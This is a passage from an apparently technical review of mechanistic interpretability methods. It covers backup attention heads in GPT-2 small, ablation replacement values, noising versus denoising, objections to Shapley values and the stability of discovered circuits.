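An irrelevant head n also has activation 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model q is 1, so the answer has strength 1 whatever a is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a is 1 − q = 0. Ablating n also changes nothing, and its gradient is also 0. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect therefore rates b and n equally. But when the primary set is ablated, also ablating b eliminates the answer, while ablating n still changes nothing.

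In this proof, b is active throughout and the primary set masks its effect, although Gong and colleagues call b dormant. The formula is an OR gate, which makes b a saturating backup. A similar argument works for a silent backup, because in the intact model it can look the same as a head that would write in the same direction but never becomes active.

The proof does not cover every measurement of an intact model. Researchers can identify the backups well by ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the end of the sentence to the right name, or by how closely the size of their output tracks the size of the name movers' output. The first ranking requires knowing what name movers do, which a researcher studying a new behaviour would not know.

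The table uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to compare rankings of the 141 heads outside the primary set. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
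| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity of output size to the name movers | 0.93 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation with the wrong primary set | about 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. This demanding control shows that the method's results depend on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

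The ranking is less clean than the AUC suggests. Only four of the eight labelled backups are in the top eight places, and six are in the top 20. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be real backups without the label. After the name movers were ablated, the labelled backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of all the remaining heads rose by 1.17, so just over half of the direct repair came from heads without the label.

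Circularity is also a risk, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues addressed this by making a second list of backups from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. The list contained five heads, three of which were on the original list, and Conditional Co-Ablation identified all five with an AUC of 0.983.

To test whether the top-ranked heads repair the damage, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the ablation. Freezing the method's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the labelled eight and 0.27 for random heads.

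They also measured incompleteness, the difference between how strongly a circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but identified the labelled backups much less well. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response without containing the same heads.

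The scores are a weaker guide to how much repair each head does. They correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests that used four groups of IOI heads as the primary set, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

### Backups that do not respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the eight labelled backups one by one. The table shows how much ablating each head lowers the logit difference, first with the name movers intact and then with them ablated. The descriptions of the heads come from Wang and colleagues.

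| Head | Behaviour | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | copies both names equally | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | copies both names equally | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John" and writes against it | 0.34 | 0.36 |
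| 11.2 | attends more to the first "John" and copies it | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers barely change when the name movers are removed. Most of the growth comes from heads 11.2 and 10.2, and 11.2 normally favours the wrong name. Resemblance to the name movers is evidently a poor guide to which heads compensate for their removal.

This seems to conflict with the other two studies, possibly because the three teams replaced the ablated outputs differently. Wang and colleagues used averages, Gong and colleagues used zeros by default, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a matching sentence with unrelated names. But when Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with four kinds of replacement, the AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, so the choice of replacement matters little for the ranking as a whole. It could still matter for individual heads,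 since a high AUC over eight backups is possible even if a few of them do not respond. The four kinds also did not include the matching sentence that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

A more likely reason is that the teams measured different effects. Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues let all later components respond. A head might write the right name more strongly once the name movers are gone, while the total effect of ablating it stays the same because later heads compensate for its loss too. This compensation can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating name mover 9.6 alone raised the logit difference by 0.47, even though that head writes the right name.

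The selection rule may also be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues applied a 2% cut-off, which they describe as arbitrary, to each head's importance after the ablation, and did not require that importance to have grown. If the threshold was 2% of the model's usual logit difference of 3.56, it was about 0.07. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 exceed that figure in both columns of the table, so they could have qualified as backups without responding to the ablation. Head 9.0 could not have qualified this way, so the difference between direct and total effects is the better explanation for that head. Measuring both effects for every head, before and after the same ablation, would settle the question.

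According to measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, heads 10.10 and 10.1 each add about 0.1 to the logit difference whether or not the name movers are intact. If the measurements are right, both heads belong in an explanation of the ordinary output, and the question of whether backups deserve credit doesn't arise for them. It does arise for heads such as 10.2, whose effect grows sixfold when the name movers are not intact, and 11.2, whose effect changes sign.

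## How replacement values and the direction of patching change the result

To define the value function v(S) behind a Shapley value, the researcher must choose what values replace the outputs of ablated components. Path patching requires the same choice for the routes it corrupts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution. The direction of patching also matters, because noising and denoising can identify different components.

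### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Suppose three heads contribute to an output of C + 2S² + D. Head C always writes 3, S writes 1 or −1, and D writes 0 or 2. S and D vary independently, with each value equally likely. The table shows the average size of the change in output when a researcher replaces one head's value.

| Replacement | C | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The head's average | 0 | 2 | 1 |
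| Its value on a random prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The constant that does least damage | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks C first and D last, mean ablation ranks S first, and the other two methods assign importance only to D. C's output is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information, but zero ablation removes it anyway. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. Mean ablation leaves C unchanged but sets S to 0, a value that S never writes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) attributes the case for resampling to Chan and colleagues, who argued that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations that can occur.

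Zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation, but it can still be useful. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, mean ablation often barely distinguished the groups of heads being compared. The paper therefore used zero ablation, but interpreted a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information the model needs, and spoofing inserts misleading information. Suppose a model uses one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If it receives the component's value from the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and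 the loss is infinite. A resampled value would cause this error half the time.

Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deletion alone. It replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent. Zero and the mean are also constants, and resampling amounts to picking a constant at random, so none of these methods can do less damage on average than the best constant. Li and Janson attribute any extra damage to spoofing.

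The comparison of methods covered the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with the one it takes on a matching sentence with unrelated names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
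| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation and counterfactual ablation therefore rank the components quite differently. The agreement between optimal and counterfactual ablation is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

The replacement also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for circuits that could outperform the one researchers had found by hand for IOI. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size reduced the loss by only 29%. With mean, resampled and counterfactual replacements, even smaller circuits reduced it by 84% to 85%. The handmade circuit thus seems close to the best for its size with optimal constants, but poor with the other three replacements. Li and Janson argue that spoofing makes it look worse than it is. But tuned constants could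 also make a circuit look better than it is by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has backup heads, which makes that argument less convincing.

The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. When Bair and colleagues replaced the outputs of their five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B with averages, accuracy fell by 36.3 percentage points, compared with 40.6 when they used zeros. This difference was smaller than the variation between data samples. However, they had selected the heads using only zero ablation, so the comparison does not show whether mean ablation would have selected the same ones.

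### Random noise or another number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed that the replacement value can determine which heads seem important. GPT-2 small usually continues their number prompts, such as "The organization estimates that 42-", with another number. For each head, they substituted its output from a run in which they either added random noise to the number or changed it to a different number. The table shows the probability of a numerical completion, which was 88.1% in the unaltered model.

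| Heads altered | Random noise | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Substituting another number preserves this information, while noise destroys it. The drops for the individual heads are small but fit this explanation.

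The results for all the heads together suggest that substituting another number affects which number the model predicts, while noise affects whether it predicts a number at all. Among numerical completions only, substituting another number changed the model's predictions more than noise did, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 3.393 compared with 0.883. A researcher studying how the model uses the number's value can leave out heads 5.6 and 6.1, but one studying how it recognises numbers should include them.

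Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect that using another number as the replacement keeps the activations closer to normal than using noise. But they point out that, without knowing the true mechanism, nobody can say conclusively which set of heads better represents it.

Each replacement therefore tests something different:

| Replacement | What a large effect can mean |
|---|---|
| Zero | The network needs something from the component, perhaps only its constant output |
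| Mean | The network needs what varies between prompts, or handles the average value badly |
| Value from a random prompt | The network needs a value that fits this prompt, or the wrong value misleads it |
| Value from a matched prompt | The component carries the difference between the two prompts |
| Value from a noisy prompt | The component depends on the words that the noise obscured |
| Optimal constant | No fixed value is a good substitute for the component |

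### Coalitions that never occur in use

A common objection to Shapley values is that they mostly describe how a badly damaged network behaves, because most coalitions put the network in a state it never enters in normal use. Every coalition size has the same total weight, so in a model with 144 heads, about 90% of the weight in a head's score falls on states in which more than 14 of the other heads are ablated.

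The objection first arose over input features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that a model has no defined output for a partial input, so the standard method fills the gaps with values from other examples. The resulting inputs can be impossible, as in the paper's example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband". Such inputs can badly distort the scores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes experiments on models that relied entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. Researchers made the Shapley values give that feature no credit by changing the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

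Patching internal activations can also produce combinations of values that the network doesn't normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that some patches will leave the normal region unless it is a box aligned with the neurons' axes, where every combination of the neurons' normal values is also normal. For each of the three common intervention methods they tested, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

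An unusual state is harmless if later layers respond as they would to a normal one. Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case, a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. They took the average difference between the activations of the two classes and added it to a class B input. Only the third unit became active, and the network chose class A. This result appears to confirm that the direction represents the class, but it came from a pathway that neither class normally uses.

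One reply is to use resampled values, so that each component has an output it could normally produce. The combination of values can still be impossible, as in the circle example. Taking all the replacements from one corrupted prompt helps further. *Circuit Fingerprints* does this for the query, key and value channels of a head. The coalition with every channel ablated then matches a normal run on the corrupted prompt, and only the coalitions that mix original and corrupted values are artificial.

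Researchers could also restrict the coalitions or the values used to fill them. Frye and colleagues replace missing features only with values that are likely given the known ones. This works poorly inside a network because, as Li and Janson note, the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value. A replacement consistent with them would nearly equal the original, so the ablation would have almost no effect. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) shows that someone can still manipulate the scores this method gives input features.

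Leaving out coalitions with many ablated components avoids the most extreme states, but the resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and may not add up to the total effect. In the example with heads F, P and B, allowing at most one ablated head leaves only one comparison per head. This is the same as single ablation, so it loses the information about backups that averaging was meant to provide.

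Defenders of Shapley values can also reply that single ablation has the same problem. Li and Janson argue that nearly any intervention on an internal component creates a combination of activations that would almost never occur naturally. Path patching does this too, since it combines activations from two prompts. The objection is still stronger against Shapley values, because they depend on states in which far more has changed. Grant and colleagues show how artificial states can mislead, but they did not test Shapley values, so their work doesn't measure how much such states distort a ranking of components.

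*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation if it is far from that component's usual range. It labels a flagged activation harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. This rule is crude because an important component can have a large, genuine effect even when its activation is unusual. The library also checks each component separately, so it can miss an impossible combination of individually normal values.

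Grant and colleagues add a training penalty to a method that learns which directions in a layer to patch. The penalty keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. In a synthetic test, it reduced their distance from the natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while the interventions still produced the intended answer over 99% of the time. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance lowers but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

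### What noising and denoising miss

In an AND gate with two components, A and B, noising finds both, as single ablation does, because corrupting either one breaks the output. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one doesn't restore the output while the other is still corrupted.

An OR gate reverses the result. Noising either component alone doesn't change the output because the other is enough to produce it, but denoising either one restores the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it.

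If A and B are the only two components and neither feeds the other, the Shapley value of each is the average of its noising and denoising scores. Each component then has a value of ½ in both gates, so the average shows that both components matter but not which gate they form.

When one component feeds another, restoring the later one also restores the information it received from the earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already includes what the head supplied. Restoring only the head does not recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing.

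In the three-head example, the result also depends on whether backup head B always writes the answer (the saturating mechanism) or writes it only when P does not (the dormant mechanism). The table shows the drop in logit difference from noising each head and the gain from denoising it.

| Head | Noising, both mechanisms | Denoising, saturating | Denoising, dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
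| P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Denoising F restores the whole output, even though the coalition containing only F has a value of 0, because P and B can respond to F's restored output during denoising but stay ablated in the coalition. Denoising also detects the backup B if B is already writing the answer, but not if B is dormant, since its clean output is zero. Patching one head at a time, in either direction, can therefore miss a dormant backup.

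### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising to sort the edges of the IOI circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Each gate consists of a receiving component and its senders. An AND gate needs every sender, an OR gate needs only one, and the receiver in an ADDER gate adds up the senders' separate contributions.

To reproduce the model's output, a circuit needs every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit will discard the other OR edges. Disabling the behaviour requires removing every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate. Both tasks require all the ADDER edges.

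Most search methods use noising. Chen and colleagues tested three of them on a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. The next step computed ReLU(x − 1) for the AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for the OR gate, where x is the sum of the two outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. All three methods found both AND edges. For the OR gate, attribution patching found neither edge, while greedy search, which removes edges one at a time, and a learned mask each found one. Which edge they found depended on the search order for greedy search and on the starting values for the mask. Denoising reversed the results for the two gates.

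The combined procedure runs each search in both directions, noising and denoising. For greedy search and attribution patching, it adds the two scores for each edge. For the learned-mask method, it trains two masks separately and averages them. An edge that only noising finds counts as AND, one that only denoising finds counts as OR, and one that both find counts as ADDER.

Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small, using IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task. Removing the combined circuits reduced performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, so the combined circuits contained more of the components necessary for the tasks. The improvement was largest for attribution patching, as the toy model predicted.

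The combined procedure also made the circuits vary less between runs. The researchers ran each search 30 times and counted how many edges differed between each pair of circuits. For IOI circuits with 5,000 edges, the combined procedure lowered the average difference by about 510 edges for learned masks, 127 for greedy search and 15 for attribution patching. This supports the idea that methods using only noising had selected arbitrarily among interchangeable OR edges.

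The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found with noising alone, except with attribution patching, where they were clearly more faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage over existing circuits.

The gate labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, the extra ADDER edges can look like AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping about the same number in both directions. But if the numbers are exactly equal, the circuit must have as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the network. The proportions of the gates are therefore weak evidence about how the model works.

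### Scoring removal and recovery together

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combine two tests to select a set of heads instead of classifying edges. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As and a cue to answer. They measure how much the model's preference between two words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. They call this change the count effect, and score each set of heads by

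removal = 1 − |count effect after zero ablation| / |original count effect|

recovery = 1 − |original count effect − change from patching| / |original count effect|.

To measure recovery, they replace the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts with the other count. They do this in both directions and average the two scores. A score of 1 is perfect, and a patch that changes the preference too much also lowers the score.

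It helps to use both tests because each can mislead in a different way. Ablating heads can reduce the count effect just by disrupting the model, while patching them can reproduce the effect even if other heads would preserve it after ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, reports a similar problem in one Llama model. Keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved much of the model's accuracy, but ablating this set did much less damage than ablating the selected circuit.

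Li and colleagues add heads greedily, weighting removal and recovery equally and scoring each candidate together with the heads already chosen. The table compares their results for Pythia-410M with a baseline that chose the same number of heads by sensitivity alone.

| Order of symbols | Heads | Removal, combined | Recovery, combined | Removal, baseline | Recovery, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
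| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.704 | 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.831 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.895 | 0.716 |

The combined score improved recovery but slightly worsened removal for every order. The value of this trade-off depends on whether a researcher wants to reproduce an effect or disable it.

Li and colleagues also repeated the tests with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs. The lowest scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 for removal and from 0.57 to 0.84 for recovery, depending on the order of the symbols. The selected heads therefore mattered under every replacement, but some sets no longer met the study's thresholds for a strong result, 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

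In a separate test, the model was given 16 short reports and had to identify which of two states more of them supported. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore also affected accuracy on ordinary language, but this result doesn't establish whether they weigh the evidence or only help produce "yes" or "no".

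## What a Shapley score or a sufficient set of routes establishes

Both methods support only limited conclusions, even after a researcher has chosen the replacement values and patching direction. A Shapley value gives a component's share of a total, and critics doubt that this share shows what would happen if someone changed the component. Path patching can show that a set of routes is enough to reproduce an output on the tested prompts, but a different set might be enough too.

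### Objections to the axioms

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the Shapley axioms do not match what people want from an explanation. They wrote about input features and mainly criticize the additivity axiom. They point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning, and that dropping the axiom allows other rules. One such rule gives zero to every null player and divides the total equally among the rest.

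An equal split would be useless for a linear model, because an input with a tiny effect would receive as much as one with a large effect. Kumar and colleagues accept that the Shapley value does well here, since it gives each independent input its coefficient times its distance from its average. But the Shapley value does no better than an equal split when a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero. Every incomplete coalition then has a value of zero, so all the inputs receive equal shares whatever their sizes.

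Components in an AND gate also receive equal shares. The complaint about equal shares is weaker there, because ablating either component removes the whole effect. It still matters if a researcher wants to strengthen or weaken a component instead of removing it. Suppose two heads output 1 and 100, and a later layer multiplies the two outputs. With zero ablation, each head has a Shapley value of 50. But raising the first head's output by 1 adds 100 to the product, while raising the second's by 1 adds 1.

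Another objection is that people usually prefer to explain an event by a necessary cause. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. The temperature is a better explanation than either mutation because neither mutation is necessary. This example has the same structure as the three-head example, with the temperature as F and the mutations as P and B. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives two thirds of the credit to the temperature and a sixth to each mutation. A defender could reply that the temperature still ranks first, and that the mutations' shares reflect a real need for one of them. The example is therefore an objection to dividing the credit but not to the ranking.

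The choice of players causes more trouble. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input can change the Shapley values of the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. This objection applies fully to components, because the network's structure does not determine whether two heads count as one component or two. If a researcher treats P and B as a single component, F and the pair form an AND gate and receive 2 each, so F's value falls from 8/3 to 2 without any change to the network.

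One objection to Shapley values for inputs mostly doesn't apply to components. Shapley values for inputs often explain why an output differs from the average output, but there may be no possible input that produces that average. With components, a researcher can take all the replacement values from one corrupted prompt, so the scores divide the difference between two outputs that the network actually produces.

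Three papers from 2023 test Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance, under which an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions in which a relevant input scores zero while an irrelevant input has a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to averaging over coalitions that an explanation should exclude.

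A relevant component can also score zero. In the earlier counterweight example, B has a Shapley value of 0, yet F and B are enough to keep the right answer ahead whether or not P is intact.

### What a score reveals about a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

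The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly higher credit score would help a loan applicant. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two answers. Sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second answer when it is true, and specificity is the chance of choosing the first when that is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both for the least favourable model and prove that

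specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which already reaches this limit.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the input is 0, the baseline is 1, and the output at 0 is 5. Completeness fixes the score at 5 minus the output at 1. As the input increases from 0, one model's output could rise and another's could fall, and both could then bend to reach 2 at the baseline. The input gets a score of 3 in both models, although a small increase in it has opposite effects on their outputs. The proof requires inputs that vary continuously, a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and a family of models flexible enough to bend in this way. Most neural networks qualify. The theorem does not apply to the gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient depends only on the slope at the input.

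A worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took models of the form axⁿ − x and drew the coefficient a from a normal distribution. For the baselines they chose, a complete and linear score had the opposite sign to the true slope in 25% to 50% of models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients were little better than guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower an input, or whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

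The theorem does not directly cover ablation, because a component is either intact or ablated, with no small change in between. But the idea behind its proof still shows that, with at least two components, a component's Shapley value does not determine how much the output would fall if that component alone were ablated. Suppose A and B are the only components. A's Shapley value φ is the average of its contribution when B is ablated and its contribution when B is intact. The latter is the drop in output, c, from ablating A alone. Any φ is compatible with any c, because A's contribution when B is ablated can be 2φ − c. For example, if an AND gate and an OR gate each produce an output of 2, A has a score of 1 in both, but ablating A alone reduces the output by 2 in the AND gate and by nothing in the OR gate.

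Scaling a component's output up or down is again a continuous change. The theorem then applies directly to heads in the same layer, whose outputs act as inputs to the rest of the network, provided that the later layers could come from a flexible enough family.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that the value is a component's expected contribution when the state of the others is uncertain, not a prediction about ablating that component. They also point out that estimating it requires measuring many coalitions, and a researcher who keeps those measurements can look up the effect of a particular ablation or run it separately. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task and querying the model directly. Both replies are sound, but they imply that the score alone is not enough to predict the effect of a particular ablation.

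A defender of Shapley values could also argue that real networks are not worst cases. If a component contributes about the same amount to every coalition, its Shapley value is close to the effect of ablating it. Ghorbani and Zou's removal tests also show that high scores can identify filters that harm performance when removed together. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments weaken this argument for input scores, but they don't show how often component scores are misleading.

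Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning an order of components. Adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged, so the scores do not have to add up to a particular total. The method also optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This defence applies only to the task used in training. In the earlier four-head example, the best order for building circuits puts P above the minor head M, although ablating P alone changes nothing and ablating M causes a drop of 0.5.

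*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem, checked in the proof language Lean: no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the features differently. Work on components usually concerns a single trained network, so the theorem matters only if a researcher extends a ranking to retrained versions.

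### Sufficient, but neither complete nor unique

The problem with path patching is that many different sets of routes can pass the same test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical voters. Suppose five voters all vote for the right answer on the clean input and against it on the corrupted one. If a researcher corrupts any two, the other three still win, so the output does not change and the average unexplained effect (AUE) is zero. Ten sets of three voters pass this test, and two of those sets can share only one voter.

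Testing necessity does not narrow the choice, because each of the ten sufficient sets is also necessary in the sense that corrupting its three voters, while leaving the other two clean, reverses the result. Yet none of the sets correctly predicts how edits affect the full network. If one voter in a three-voter circuit fails, the circuit's result reverses, but the full network still has a four-to-one majority for the original result.

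Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would by default prefer an explanation with three voters to one with five because it is simpler, so searching for a small circuit tends to produce an incomplete one. They expect a similar effect in real networks when several correlated signals feed into a function that saturates. Most of the signals are enough to saturate it, so including the rest barely lowers the AUE.

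Errors in opposite directions can cancel when researchers compare average outputs. The AUE avoids this, but it can still hide a rare failure. A circuit that is exact on 99 prompts and wrong by 10 on one has an AUE of only 0.1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest error instead when rare failures matter.

The percentage explained can also be misleadingly high. If a model is usually right and very confident, corrupting every route raises its loss enormously. Even a poor hypothesis then looks good, because its error is small compared with that increase.

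A low AUE also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Some routes may seem unimportant because the tested prompts never require them, or because two routes cancel each other out on those prompts but would not on others. For example, the eight heads that explained 98.0% of the effect on the number prompts might explain much less for a differently worded sentence. Proving a hypothesis by path patching would require testing every possible input.

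### Whether circuits are stable and specific

Three studies from 2026 tested how far real circuits behave like the sets of voters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The model read five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and had to produce the target. They took the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

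The circuits differed in many of their edges. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches. But across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on the test words from another search of the same band as on their own, with average accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017.

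Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the edges found in only one condition were specialised for it. They added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the matching condition and 73 in the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other conditions was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the matching one, so the edges were useful but not specialised. The researchers also trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. In these transformers, the tests detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

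The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy, because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Compared with keeping only the selected edges, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 points, depending on the model. A claim about routes needs the stricter test, because otherwise routes outside the circuit may be responsible for the accuracy.

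*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selects the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. The table shows results for two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP.

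| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent from prompt to prompt, but ablating one harms other tasks about as much as its own, probably because many tasks need the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits are MLP layers. Addition is an exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary greatly between prompts.

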